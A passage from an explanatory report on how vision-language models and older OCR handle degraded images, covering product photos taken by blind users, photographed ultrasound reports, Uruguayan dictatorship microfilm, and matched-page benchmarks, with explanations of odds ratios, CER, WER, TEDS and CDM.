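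Very small differences between photographs could affect whether the models identified a product. All four models failed to identify a box of the cough medicine Mucinex when the photograph was blurred, rotated 90 degrees and missing half of the initial *M*. Three of the four identified it in another photograph that was still blurred and equally rotated but showed the whole *M*.

Curved labels made little difference to accuracy, although survey respondents had complained about round bottles and cans. On low-quality photographs, GPT-4.1 identified 77.1% of products with a rounded label and 73.9% of those with neither a rounded label nor a large panel of text. Round packaging may still be a problem in practice, because respondents described having to keep turning a can to find what they wanted, while the test used only photographs that already showed enough to identify the product.

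### What an 88.3% fall in the odds means

Because faults occur together, the table does not isolate the effect of each one. Garg and colleagues used logistic regression for that, a method that estimates how several conditions jointly affect the chance of a yes-or-no result. The result here is whether the caption was correct. The method works with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

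odds = p / (1 − p)

A model that is right 80% of the time has odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. The regression adds up the contributions of the conditions on a logarithmic scale:

ln(odds) = β₀ + β₁ × blur + β₂ × framing + β₃ × rotation + …

Each fault counts as 1 if at least two crowdworkers reported it and 0 otherwise. The other terms cover the model, the type of label and combinations of conditions. Since the scale is logarithmic, a fault with coefficient β multiplies the odds by e^β. Blur had a coefficient of −2.1414, so it multiplied the odds of a correct caption by about 0.117, a reduction of 88.3%.

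Accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points, much less than the 88.3% fall in the odds of a correct answer. The starting value β₀ was 3.6402, which gives odds of about 38 to 1, or 97.4% correct. Multiplying those odds by 0.117 leaves about 4.5 to 1, or 81.7% correct.

The paper presents the 88.3% figure as a result for all four models. It strictly applies only to GPT-4.1 on an otherwise good photograph of a product without a curved label or text panel, because the equation has separate terms for how blur affects the other models. For the same kind of photograph, poor framing cut the odds by 84.5% and rotation by 79.5%.

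A percentage fall in the odds of a correct answer is a poor way to compare models that start from different accuracies. In separate regressions, blur cut those odds by 93.8% for GPT-4.1 and by 84.3% for Llama. When the odds are converted back into accuracy, however, Llama fell further, from about 86% to 48%, compared with about 98% to 79% for GPT-4.1. The regressions are more useful for comparing the effects of different image faults on one model. Molmo, for example, was affected most by rotation and Gemini by poor framing, so their developers would need different extra training images.

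When two faults occurred together, they did less damage than expected from their separate effects. If blur and poor framing each cut the odds independently, GPT-4.1 would get about 41% of photographs with both faults right, but the fitted estimate is about 70%. Garg and colleagues suggest that once a photograph is bad enough, a further fault makes little difference. Image selection could also produce this pattern, because the test excluded photographs that people could not describe, and photographs with two severe faults were the most likely to be excluded for that reason.

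### Weaknesses of the comparison

The good and bad photographs show different products, so image quality may not account for the whole drop from 98.5% to 74.9%. Awkward packages could be harder both to photograph and to name. Large text panels appeared in 12% of the low-quality images and 5% of the high-quality ones. The regression adjusts for text panels, but not for small print or obscure brands. Comparing good and bad photographs of the same products would remove this doubt.

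Most of the exclusions make the models look better than they would in use. The final low-quality set includes only photographs that at most one worker in five called unrecognisable. The team also cut the low-quality product images by a third, from 1,696 to 1,130, while the high-quality set stayed at 729. The remaining images are damaged but legible, so the errors come from the models. But users also submit photographs like the excluded ones, and the experiment does not measure whether a model would decline to caption those that are illegible.

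Garg and colleagues cite earlier work by Davis, Xie and Gurari, which found that only 46% of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packaging were legible. The 39 people who mostly rely on AI for medicine labels are probably sending many pictures worse than those in the test.

The study barely covers glare. Only eight of the 1,130 low-quality photographs had four or more votes for being too bright, and Garg and colleagues left brightness, darkness and obstruction out of the regression because there were too few cases. Overexposed pictures are already uncommon in VizWiz, and just over 40% of them are unrecognisable, which helps explain why so few remained after filtering. "Too bright" is also broader than glare, since it covers washed-out pictures as well as reflections on part of a shiny packet.

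The results don't show accuracy in everyday use either, because calculating it would require knowing the share of photographs at each quality level. The study compares photographs from the two ends of the quality range, and 44% of the 14,398 images that passed the first filter belonged to neither group, often because the workers disagreed. The test also treats blur as either present or absent, although a slightly blurred photograph might cause no trouble.

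Under the strict marking, a caption that stopped at "a can of beans" counted as a failure, just like one that named strawberries. The accuracy figures therefore combine captions that leave a user uninformed with captions that mislead them.

### Newer models on VizWiz images

All four models are old by late 2026. The dataset is still in use, and CVPR's *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2026) lists a workshop on it at the computer vision conference that June. But recent published results on these photographs come from small models, and results for the strongest current systems seem to be missing. GPT-4.1 already identified 98.5% of products in good photographs, so newer models have room to improve mainly on the bad ones, and how much they have improved is unknown.

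*Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People* (Azim, Borg and colleagues, 2026) tested several small open models on VizWiz questions. In a preliminary trial on 50 photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an accuracy of 0.602 and Gemma3-4B had 0.376. These scores cannot be compared with those for product captions because the questions and scoring were different. The paper also did not separate good photographs from bad ones.

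Azim and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model bases its answer on the relevant part of the picture. They hid different parts of each image and marked those that changed the answer most when hidden. They compared the marked area with the area that people had outlined as containing the answer. The overlap, divided by the total area covered by both, averaged 0.43 for Qwen and 0.45 for Gemma, where 1 would be a perfect match. A correct answer that depends on the wrong area could be a lucky guess. But the method relies on separate software to cut the picture into parts, and the researchers say they can't yet tell whether that software or the models caused the low scores.

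### Warnings about a bad photograph

Better photographs would prevent many of these errors, and both leading apps try to help users take them. Two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photograph was the hardest part of getting a caption. Most needed two or three attempts.

Seeing AI beeps faster as the user moves the phone closer to a product's barcode, then takes a photograph and reads out the product's name, according to Microsoft's *Seeing AI app is now available in the iOS App Store*. A barcode identifies the exact product, so nobody has to read the label, but the user has to find the barcode first. Reflections can interfere with the scan, and Lighthouse Guild, which teaches blind people to use the app, advises turning the product or moving to different light.

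In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 14 of the people who commented on the beeps were positive and 27 were negative or mixed. One described using them as "a game of hot and cold". Others found that the guidance pushed them to fit the whole object into view when they needed only a small part of it. Some respondents also noted that holding a phone steady or turning a package precisely is difficult for people with other disabilities.

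Be My AI gives feedback after the user takes a photograph, and may report that the image is blurry. Be My Eyes' *How to Get the Most Out of Be My AI* (2026) recommends asking it how to take a better picture and then trying again. The guide also recommends standing with your back to the light to reduce shadows and glare. In the survey, 26 people liked this feedback and 21 had mixed or negative views. A common complaint was that the app reported a bad photograph without explaining how to fix it. One person found it "tough to figure out sometimes if it's a lighting, placement, or angle issue."

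Respondents also rated how well their usual app helped them recognise each fault, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (to a great extent). Be My AI averaged 2.92 for blur and 2.26 for a hand covering the product, while Seeing AI averaged 2.27 and 1.81. After an app rejected a photograph, only six of the 86 people felt very or extremely confident that they knew why.

To give a more specific warning, software must identify the fault. Chiu and colleagues tried five existing programs that score image quality, and none could separate recognisable VizWiz photographs from unrecognisable ones, possibly because developers had trained most of them on artificially damaged pictures. General VLMs are not reliable at identifying faults either. *DistortBench* (2026) tested 18 models on identifying image distortions, and only Qwen3.5 27B beat the human average of 60.2%.

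A confident caption does not mean that the photograph was good. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports on three small open models that answered questions about increasingly blurred images. Depending on the model, 29% to 48% of answers stayed the same at every level of blur, even when it hid the outlines of objects. Many of those answers were correct, but a user could not tell from them that the picture had become almost useless.

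The caption experiment could not test for such warnings because the models were told not to mention blur, not to say that an object was only partly visible, and to avoid vague language. Without those instructions, some of the wrong captions might have come with a caution. Asking for caution does not fully solve the problem, though. Garg and colleagues cite a test on similarly poor images in which the best prompt for declining to answer reached an accuracy of only 0.78. They would prefer a model to withhold only the details it is unsure of, and some developers now try to train models to do this. A user would then hear "a can of Great Value beans, variety unreadable" and could decide whether to turn the can and take another picture.

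## Photographed ultrasound reports and microfilmed archives

Unlike a blind shopper, who can't compare a caption with the tin, hospital staff and historians can compare a transcription with the page. But they rarely have time to do so for thousands of pages, so they often decide which system to trust by its average error rate. In two 2026 studies of real damaged documents, VLMs made fewer errors than older OCR on most measures. The study of archives also examined the remaining errors and found fluent words, and even people's names, that were not on the page.

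### Sixty ultrasound reports from India

*Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (Neveditsin, Lingras and colleagues, 2026) uses pregnancy scan reports from a clinical partner in India. Staff there print a summary of each scan, attach it to the patient's chart and photograph it with a phone. The photograph then goes into the hospital's computer system or to the patient in a secure message. The researchers collected 340 of these reports, with the patients' details removed, and transcribed a random 60 by hand.

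Three annotators rated each photograph from 1 (absent or negligible) to 3 (severe) for blur, rotation, uneven light, text showing through from the back of the sheet, and distracting background. The averages were between 1.26 and 1.48, so the typical photograph had only mild faults. But the photographs were small, averaging 968 by 1,237 pixels. If the paper was A4 and filled the frame, that is about 117 dots per inch, and a line of ten-point type would be about 16 pixels tall. The annotators did not rate compression, but the average file was only 82 kilobytes, which suggests that compression was strong.

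Neveditsin and colleagues ran eight systems on the photographs. Tesseract is a long-established free OCR program. PaddleOCR, docTR and Surya are conventional two-stage pipelines. GOT-OCR 2.0 reads the whole page in one step with an image encoder and a small language decoder. The other three are general-purpose VLMs small enough to run on one graphics card.

| System | CER (%) | WER (%) | Numbers copied exactly (%) | Seconds per page | Graphics memory (GiB) |
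|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 18.9 | 27.6 | 75.6 | 0.6 | none |
| PaddleOCR | 11.1 | 18.3 | 67.4 | 14.1 | none |
| docTR | 10.8 | 17.3 | 88.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Surya | 13.5 | 22.0 | 82.1 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| GOT-OCR 2.0 | 10.1 | 39.5 | 83.2 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| InternVL3.5 | 4.0 | 9.6 | 92.7 | 11.1 | 16.8 |
| Phi-4 MM | 3.5 | 7.5 | 94.4 | 66.8 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3.1 | 7.8 | 95.0 | 54.9 | 18.3 |

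Qwen2.5-VL made fewer than a third as many character errors as docTR, a gap too large to be due to sampling chance. GOT-OCR 2.0 has an unusually high WER because it sometimes dropped or added spaces, which makes whole words count as errors even when most of their characters are correct. Its CER is about the same as docTR's, so attaching a language decoder to an image encoder is not enough to match the accuracy of the three VLMs.

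Neveditsin and colleagues gave every system the photographs without straightening them or evening out the light. Among the older systems, Tesseract's errors rose with blur and shadow, docTR's with rotation, and Surya's with text showing through from the back. A clinic that straightened its photographs first might therefore see a smaller gap between docTR and the VLMs. The VLMs' errors had little connection with any of the five faults, and the researchers interpret this as robustness. But the test used only 60 photographs, most of them mildly damaged, so it could easily have missed a moderate weakness.

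A distinctive fault of the VLMs was that they sometimes also transcribed parts of another document visible in the background. This counted as an error because the annotators had left such text out of the reference transcription. In a patient's file, this could be worse than a misspelling, because a line from someone else's report would look like a finding about this patient.

### Numbers and medical terms

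A pregnancy report consists largely of measurements and dates, but CER in this study ignored even decimal points, because the researchers removed punctuation before computing it. A system that read 3.5 as 35 would lose nothing in CER. They therefore scored numbers separately on the unaltered text, where 35 counts as wrong:

numeric accuracy = numbers reproduced exactly / numbers in the true text

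Among the older systems, PaddleOCR and docTR had almost the same CER, but docTR copied 88.4% of numbers exactly and PaddleOCR only 67.4%. A clinic that chose between them by CER could have picked PaddleOCR and ended up with nearly three times as many lost or altered numbers.

The best VLM still missed or changed one number in 20. The score does not separate missing numbers from wrong ones, which are harder to notice. It also does not directly penalize numbers the system adds, because the denominator includes only numbers in the true text.

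For Tesseract, PaddleOCR, Surya and GOT-OCR 2.0, pages with a high CER also tended to have more damaged numbers. The VLMs and docTR showed no clear link once the researchers controlled for page length and the share of digits. Neveditsin and colleagues consider this encouraging because the VLMs' remaining errors mostly lie outside the numbers. But if CER and numeric accuracy are unrelated, a measurement taken from a page with very few errors overall is no more likely to be correct than one from a page with many.

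The reports use Indian medical English, such as "liquor is adequate" for a sufficient amount of amniotic fluid, or "cardiac activity is appreciated" where a North American doctor would write "present". Neveditsin and colleagues suggest that such phrases may be difficult for models trained mainly on Western records. A VLM that replaced "appreciated" with "present" would do no medical harm, but a similar substitution could change a drug or a diagnosis. The study doesn't score medical terms separately, and its overall error rates don't measure how often such harmful changes occurred.

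### Why the clinic needs a small model

Neveditsin and colleagues tested models that a clinic could run on its own machines. They left out the largest commercial models because privacy rules and hospital policies often restrict sending records to an outside company.

The vision-language models need more time and more powerful hardware than docTR. At the speeds in the table, 10,000 reports would take docTR a little over two hours, InternVL3.5 about 31 hours and Qwen2.5-VL more than six days. These times are for a workstation with an expensive 80-gigabyte graphics card. The researchers estimate that a consumer card with about 20 gigabytes could run either vision-language model, though probably more slowly. For a large backlog, InternVL3.5 looks like the sensible compromise, since it is five times as fast as Qwen2.5-VL and its CER is less than one percentage point higher.

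Libraries and archives have similar reasons to prefer local models. Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026) argues that open models let underfunded institutions keep control of their data and avoid paying for each page. It adds that customers of Transkribus, a service popular with historians, can train a model on their own collection but cannot easily take that model elsewhere.

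### Microfilm from the Uruguayan dictatorship

In 2006 Azucena Berrutti, Uruguay's defence minister, discovered boxes of microfilmed documents from the military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Belzarena, Mowlavi and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving OCR using internal document redundancy* that scanning the rolls produced more than two million images. Most show typewritten reports by government agencies. Historians and human rights investigators use the archive to reconstruct what the state did and identify its victims.

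Typewriter ribbons left too much or too little ink on the pages, and stamps and dirt cover some of the text. The scanner recorded every pixel as black or white, so faint strokes could vanish and specks of dirt could become as dark as letters. Uruguay's national human rights institution allowed the release of 175 pages without sensitive personal information. Belzarena and colleagues graded 74 of them as high quality, 55 as medium and 46 as low. They produced the reference text by correcting Tesseract's output by hand, which may favour Tesseract slightly, because any mistake the correctors missed would count as the right answer.

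Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, ran 17 systems on these pages, all on their own computers for privacy. If a model could take instructions, they told it to preserve spelling, dates and numbers, to invent nothing, and to mark unreadable text as "[ilegible]". They ran one model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, both with and without a reasoning step before the answer, which brought the total to 18 results. The table shows ten of them.

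| System | Kind | Mean CER (%) | Median CER (%) | Mean WER (%) | Median WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 with reasoning | General VLM | 11.17 | 1.72 | 15.12 | 5.01 |
| Qwen 3.6 | General VLM | 9.19 | 2.01 | 18.58 | 5.54 |
| Gemma 4 | General VLM | 10.06 | 3.27 | 24.29 | 9.40 |
| Surya | Specialist VLM | 8.87 | 4.00 | 19.13 | 11.38 |
| Qianfan-OCR | Specialist VLM | 23.75 | 4.45 | 37.69 | 12.77 |
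| DeepSeek-OCR2 | Specialist VLM | 22.45 | 6.20 | 43.65 | 16.14 |
| docTR | Older OCR | 10.23 | 5.74 | 31.43 | 25.15 |
| PP-OCRv5 | Older OCR | 10.87 | 8.18 | 27.33 | 22.42 |
| Tesseract | Older OCR | 20.92 | 11.86 | 41.21 | 29.63 |
| EasyOCR | Older OCR | 25.41 | 20.70 | 59.47 | 62.28 |

(Gardella and colleagues class Surya as a VLM, while Neveditsin and colleagues grouped it with the pipelines.)

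The median CER is the error rate of the middle page when pages are ranked from best to worst. Twelve of the 14 VLM results have a lower median CER than docTR, the best of the older systems. But docTR has a lower mean CER than nine of the 14, including Qwen 3.6 with reasoning. Gardella and colleagues' claim that VLMs consistently outperform traditional systems is therefore too strong for mean CER.

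A few very bad pages can produce this pattern. For example, a model with a CER of 2% on nine pages in ten and 95% on the tenth, where it loses nearly all the text, has a median of 2% and a mean of 11.3%. These are close to the figures for Qwen 3.6 with reasoning. Gardella and colleagues found pages where VLMs skipped large areas of text or repeated the same words. An archive can catch many of these pages by looking for suspiciously short or repetitive outputs, and can then run the pages through another system. These errors are the easiest to notice, and they raise a VLM's mean CER sharply while barely changing its median. One false name on a page that looks complete has little effect on either figure.

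### Invented words and names

Researchers use "hallucination" loosely, so Gardella and colleagues set out a working definition. An error is a hallucination if the output is plausible language that contradicts the image or has no direct support in it. Reading a damaged *e* as a *c* is an ordinary recognition error, whereas writing a suitable word where the page has none is a hallucination. A smudged surname transcribed as a different, common surname might fit either description.

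They read the transcriptions and sorted the failures they found into four types, but did not count hallucinations. Their study therefore shows that such errors occur, but not how often or in which model they are most common.

One type of error is missing or repeated text. Another is corrected spelling, which was inconsistent in the VLMs' output. Qwen 3.6 with reasoning corrected the misspelt *avejas* but left *permamentes* unchanged. Out of context, *avejas* is one letter away from both *abejas* (bees) and *ovejas* (sheep), so a historian who sees only the corrected word can't know that the original was ambiguous. DocTR generally kept the original misspellings, although it sometimes added recognition errors.

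The third type is added text. On a patch too damaged for anyone to recover any words, most of the VLMs wrote plausible ones, even though they had been told to mark unreadable text. The words differed between models, and they should have been more alike if the models had been reading faint traces of ink. Some models also added names to lists of people, even where the print was clear.

In the last type of error, models changed the meaning by replacing one person's name or one country with another, and the sentence still read naturally. The original words were clearly legible in most of these cases, so a better scan would probably not have helped. The errors come from how these models balance the image against the text they predict. The prompt may have contributed, because it described the image as a typewritten document from the dictatorship, and nobody tested a version without that description.

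*Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) tested an older Qwen VLM on single lines from eighteenth-century English books. The model transcribed "rigorously enforced" as "merely enforced" and "Groans of the Britains" as "Gentleman of the Britains". A reader who saw only "merely enforced" would conclude that the rule was weak, the opposite of what the book said.

These changes hardly affect CER. The 175 Berrutti pages average about 1,960 characters. Turning "rigorously" into "merely" takes seven edits, which adds 0.36 percentage points on a page of that length. Adding an invented "Carlos Méndez" on a new line of a list takes 14 edits, or 0.71 points. A page with only these two errors would have a CER of about 1.1%, well below the median of every system in the test.

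Some researchers have tried to count such errors. *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions* (Pelgrom and Grahn) sorted 644 mistakes by GPT-4o and 4,858 by ARIA. However, it grouped them by the step that failed, such as finding the requested item or presenting it, and the task was to extract particular fields, not to transcribe whole pages. *CHURRO* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used full historical pages. According to the summary in *METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026), more than a third of the outputs from one small open model had major hallucinations. That rate comes from one weak model on difficult material, so it should not be applied to Qwen 3.6 on typewritten Spanish.

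### Two transcriptions with the same CER

Suppose an archive page contains the invented line "Juan Pérez was detained on 14 June 1976", which has 39 characters and eight words. Two systems each make three substitutions when they read it.

| Output | CER | WER | Words a spelling check would flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juan Pérez wqs detaincd on 14 Jvne 1976 | 7.7% | 37.5% | 3 |
| Juan López was detained on 14 June 1976 | 7.7% | 12.5% | 0 |

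The garbled line looks much worse, but anyone can repair it, and a search for "Pérez" still finds it. The clean line shows no sign of an error, but it names the wrong man as detained. WER makes this worse by giving the false record a score three times as good. An archive that chose its system by either measure would have no reason to avoid the false record.

Changing the year from 1976 to 1973 would take only one edit, with a CER of 2.6%.

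### What VLMs read that older OCR cannot

Such examples are not a good reason for archives to return to older OCR. On the middle page of the Berrutti test, docTR got about one word in four wrong and Qwen 3.6 with reasoning about one in 20. If docTR misreads names as often as other words, it gets about a quarter of them wrong. A garbled name may be easier to recognize as an error than a false one, but a historian searching for a missing relative's name would find neither. Names are probably harder for a VLM than ordinary words because the sentence gives fewer clues to them, but Qwen's error rate on names would have to be about five times its average for it to lose as many as docTR.

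Older OCR makes silent errors too. PaddleOCR, a conventional recogniser, missed or altered nearly a third of the numbers in the ultrasound reports, and its wrong digits look no more suspicious than a VLM's. Vesalainen and colleagues found the same problem with words when they compared their VLM with TrOCR, a dedicated OCR model that also writes text piece by piece. Many errors by both models were real words that would pass a dictionary check. The VLM's substitutions were more often fluent in context, while TrOCR was more likely to lose its place and garble a longer stretch.

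After training on about 195,000 lines of similar text, the VLM in that study had a CER of 0.60% and TrOCR had a CER of 1.05%. On the poorer black-and-white scans, the figures were 0.77% and 1.46%. Vesalainen and colleagues conclude that the lower error rate may outweigh the risk of silent changes even for demanding scholarly work, provided editors know what to look for. Narbona and Ros (2025), in *Beyond Traditional OCR*, likewise found that on historical documents, a system built only on language models made fewer errors than a complex multi-stage pipeline.

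The language patterns a VLM has learned lead it to invent some words, but also let it recover others from half their strokes. Comparing the two effects requires counting the words it recovered and the words it invented, and none of these studies includes those counts.

Another alternative to VLMs and off-the-shelf OCR is a recogniser trained on similar material. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, compared five open VLMs with two older OCR programs, Kraken and Tesseract, on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic books. On the Arabic pages, Kraken had a median CER of 3.1%, against 10.5% for the best VLM and 24.6% for Tesseract. The Kraken model had trained on the same kind of books, while Tesseract relied mainly on synthetic or modern print. On the Greek pages, Kraken and the best VLM tied at a CER of 4.1%, but Kraken had a lower WER, at 11.7% against 17.8%.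 For these books, the training material mattered more than the design of the system.

Training a recogniser requires pages that someone has already transcribed, and is most worthwhile for a large, uniform collection. Millions of typewritten pages from one government might qualify. Gardella and colleagues used the four older programs without retraining them, so the Berrutti test does not show how well such a recogniser would do on that archive. Belzarena and colleagues improved older OCR on the archive with software that groups look-alike characters across many pages. If a large majority in a group has the same label, the software gives that label to the rest. The grouping resembles the compression in Xerox's scanners, but it changes only the transcription, not the picture.

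The privacy rules kept the best commercial models out of both main studies, and these models may do better. *METATR* gives limited evidence of how much they vary. On three paragraphs from nineteenth-century German newspapers, Gemini 3 Pro had a CER of 5.7% and GPT-5.1 had 39.2%, while PeroOCR, an older system for historical documents, had 6.1%.

### Which uses can bear the remaining errors

Boillet and colleagues argue that an institution should choose a model partly by the types of error it can tolerate. Which errors are tolerable depends on what people will do with the text and whether they will look at the page again.

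Transcription errors do the least harm when the text is used for search. According to *Active History*, most researchers who work with archives want to search them, and a searcher normally opens the page image after finding a match. A false name then wastes a few minutes. Some models, such as Hunyuan OCR, also return the position of each word, so the software can highlight the match on the image for the reader to check at once.

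In search, the greater danger is that a relevant page never appears in the results. Jaud, Hamdi and colleagues (2026), in *Au-delà du CER et du WER*, measured this by adding typical OCR errors to 40,724 short encyclopedia entries and running 400 searches. They scored the top ten results from 0 to 1, with higher scores when relevant entries ranked near the top. Changing one letter in every name reduced the score of an ordinary keyword search from 0.389 to 0.145, although the documents' word error rate was only about 16%. Changing one letter in every other word, which damages far more of the text, reduced it only from 0.397 to 0.297.

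Keyword search still scored 0.355 with errors in 40% of the names, so it can tolerate a fair amount of damage. A search that accepts near matches tolerated more errors, scoring 0.341 with one wrong letter in every name, but its score fell to 0.148 with up to five wrong letters per name. This matters for VLMs because near-match search can match "Pérez" with "Pérex" but should not treat "López" as the same person. Jaud and colleagues imitated only visual mix-ups such as *rn* for *m*, so the effect of whole false names on search remains unmeasured.

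Statistics can still be useful if the transcription errors are rare, scattered and unrelated to the question. Someone counting how many reports mention a strike each year would probably get the right trend from a VLM transcription, but a count of the people in lists of prisoners would be wrong if the model adds names. Systematic corrections also harm research on language itself. The VLM in Vesalainen and colleagues' test changed "Antient" to "Ancient" and "imploy" to "employ", so a study of when the old spellings died out would date the change too early if it were based on such transcriptions.

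A few wrong digits can have a large effect on medical statistics. Suppose every report gives a measurement of 3.5 millimetres, and a system drops the decimal point in one report out of 100. The average becomes 3.8 millimetres, about 9% too high. The median stays at 3.5, and a rule that rejects impossible values would remove the 35, but neither precaution catches a 3.5 misread as 3.8. A researcher comparing two clinics also needs to know whether one takes worse photographs, because the difference in errors could look like a difference between patients.

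For legal evidence, a transcription can help investigators find the right page, but it should not replace the page. The Berrutti documents may show who was arrested, when, and on whose orders, and the examples of false names concern those facts. A person should check every name, date and number in a quoted passage against the image. Karamolegkou and colleagues recommend human review where fidelity matters, and a record of where each text came from, so that later readers can tell a machine's transcription from an editor's. Comparing the VLM's output with an older program's could help the reviewer find doubtful names, since Gardella and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of system fail in different places. But docTR gets a quarter of the words wrong, so comparing the full text would flag about 80 words on an average page. The comparison would have to be limited to names, dates and numbers.

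Error rates must be lowest in patient care, because a doctor may act on a single figure within minutes. If one number in 20 is missing or wrong, that is much better than older OCR achieves and good enough for filing or retrieving reports. But it is too many errors for a program that copies the size of a fetus or a due date into the record without review. The photograph is already in the hospital's system, so the software could show the relevant strip beside each number for staff to confirm before anyone uses it.

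## The same pages printed and photographed again

The good and bad photographs in Garg and colleagues' study showed different products, so image quality may not explain the whole gap in scores. Two test sets from 2026 avoid this problem by using phones and scanners to recapture the same pages, whose text is already known. Their main findings seem to conflict. Real5-OmniDocBench appears to show that small specialist parsers handle damaged images best, while PureDocBench appears to show that general VLMs' scores drop least.

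### What a matched design isolates

When two groups of images have different content, the gap between their scores has two parts:

gap = effect of image quality + difference in how hard the content is

Suppose a system scores 95 on clean letters, 80 on photographed receipts, and 85 on clean files of the same receipts. Photographing the receipts lowered its score by 5 points, and the other 10 points of the gap are there because the receipts are harder than the letters. A matched design tests the same content in clean and degraded versions, so differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison. The loss is the clean score minus the degraded score, and retention is the degraded score divided by the clean score.

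Most labelling errors cancel out too. If the reference text contains a wrong word, a correct transcription loses the same small amount from its score on the clean page and on the photograph. Such errors can be common. *WeVisDoc* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that confirmed 2,580 errors among 21,353 scored blocks in OmniDocBench v1.5, or about 12%.

Matched pages also help trace individual errors. In one example from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, the paper that introduces PureDocBench, a model read a price range of $99–499 a month correctly on the clean page but changed it to $39–99 on a compressed screenshot. On another page, GLM-OCR dropped the number 11 from a row of counters in both the clean and damaged versions, so the damage did not cause the error.

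A single pair is weak evidence, though. Gemini-3.1-Pro misread +11% as 112% on an unevenly lit page but read the figure correctly on a real recapture of the same page. The error may have been partly chance, and only an average over many pages can measure the effect of damage.

### Scores for tables and formulas

Both test sets score text by normalised edit distance, but comparing characters works badly for tables and formulas. A system can put every number in a table in the wrong column and still get most of the characters right.

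TEDS, short for tree-edit-distance-based similarity, treats a table as a tree that branches into rows and then cells. Software finds the cheapest set of changes that would turn the system's table into the true one:

TEDS = 1 − cost of the changes / number of elements in the larger tree

A table with three rows and two columns has ten elements: the table itself, three rows and six cells. A system that drops one cell gets a TEDS of 0.9, and one that drops a whole row (the row and its two cells) gets 0.7. A cell in the right place with the wrong text counts as only a fraction of a missing cell, equal to the share of its characters that are wrong. If a cell should contain 426,370.00 and the system writes 420,370.00, one character in ten is wrong and TEDS is 0.99. A missing cell therefore lowers the score ten times as much as this 6,000-dollar error, although a reader would notice the missing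 cell more easily.

CDM, or character detection matching, deals with a different problem. Parsers write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting code in which several different strings can draw the same formula. CDM therefore draws the system's formula and the true one as images, finds the characters in each, and matches those that agree in identity and position:

CDM = 2 × matched characters / (characters in the output + characters in the true formula)

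In one PureDocBench example, a model reading a photographed formula added a minus sign to an exponent, which gave the formula a quite different meaning. If the true formula had ten characters and all ten still matched, the CDM score would be 20/21, or about 95%.

The combined score is a plain average, with CDM and TEDS on a scale of 0 to 100:

combined score = (100 × (1 − normalised edit distance) + CDM + TEDS) / 3

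Tables and formulas make up two-thirds of PureDocBench's combined score, so it suits a publisher of scientific articles better than a library that only wants searchable text. On the clean pages, OpenOCR, a text-reading toolkit, scored zero for tables and 32.70 combined, while the general VLM GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.15 combined. The two tied on text alone, with an edit distance of 0.354.

### Generated pages in three versions

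PureDocBench has 1,475 pages, including invoices, medical records and contracts, from ten fields. Language models wrote each page as web code, people rejected those with broken layouts or repetitive content, and a browser rendered the rest as sharp images. The reference answers come from that code. Because the pages are new, models are less likely to have trained on them.

The clean version of each page is the image produced by the browser. For the digital version, the researchers used software to add one of ten kinds of damage, such as photocopier marks or uneven light, at moderate strength. For the real version, they photographed a print, a photocopy or a screen with a phone, or took a screenshot and compressed it as social media apps do. Some sheets were creased or bent, and some photographs were taken with flash, in low light or at an oblique angle.

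The 58 systems averaged about 68.8 on clean pages. They lost 3.34 points on the digital version, keeping about 95% of their clean score, and 11.61 points on the real one, keeping about 83%. The table shows 11 of the systems.

| System | Kind | Clean | Digital | Real | Loss, clean to real | Retention on real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | Specialist | 87.16 | 79.40 | 69.08 | 18.08 | 79 |
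| GLM-5.3-Flash | General VLM | 83.04 | 81.03 | 74.99 | 8.05 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5 | General VLM | 82.99 | 72.94 | 75.27 | 7.72 | 91 |
| OvisOCR2 | Specialist | 81.53 | 77.29 | 66.49 | 15.04 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General VLM | 79.97 | 79.11 | 75.73 | 4.24 | 95 |
| WeVisDoc-4B | Specialist | 79.59 | 77.99 | 69.14 | 10.45 | 87 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Specialist | 75.87 | 71.77 | 62.56 | 13.31 | 82 |
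| GPT-5.6 Sol | General VLM | 74.15 | 71.73 | 61.59 | 12.56 | 83 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | General VLM | 70.04 | 69.28 | 71.98 | −1.94 | 103 |
| Dolphin-v2 | Specialist | 65.90 | 60.24 | 44.92 | 20.98 | 68 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | Specialist | 64.46 | 59.29 | 54.24 | 10.22 | 84 |

TeleOCR leads by four points on the clean images but ranks eighth on the real images, behind six general VLMs and one other specialist. Gemini 3.6 Flash moves from sixth to first, and Gemini-3.1-Pro from 32nd to fifth.

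Something other than image quality probably held Gemini-3.1-Pro back on the clean pages, so its gain of 1.94 points on the damaged ones does not mean that damage helps it read. Its text score was almost the same on both versions, while its formula and table scores rose by two to three points. The cause may be the way it formats its output or the way its software shrinks large images, but the paper doesn't explain the result. Claude Opus 5's results are also odd, since it did better on real recaptures than on the digital version.

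General VLMs lost 9.30 points on average between the clean pages and the printed and photographed ones. Specialists that convert the whole page at once lost 12.99, and specialists that analyse the layout first lost 14.23. The order was the same on the digital version, with losses of 1.84, 4.14 and 5.17 points.

### Accuracy on the line

Research on image classifiers may help show what clean scores predict about photographs. When researchers test classifiers under a distribution shift and plot each model's score on the original test against its score on the shifted one, the points often lie close to a straight line, a pattern they call accuracy on the line. Every model does worse after the shift, but the ranking stays mostly the same.

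PureDocBench fits the pattern fairly well. The best straight line through the 58 pairs of scores is:

real score = 1.024 × clean score − 13.25

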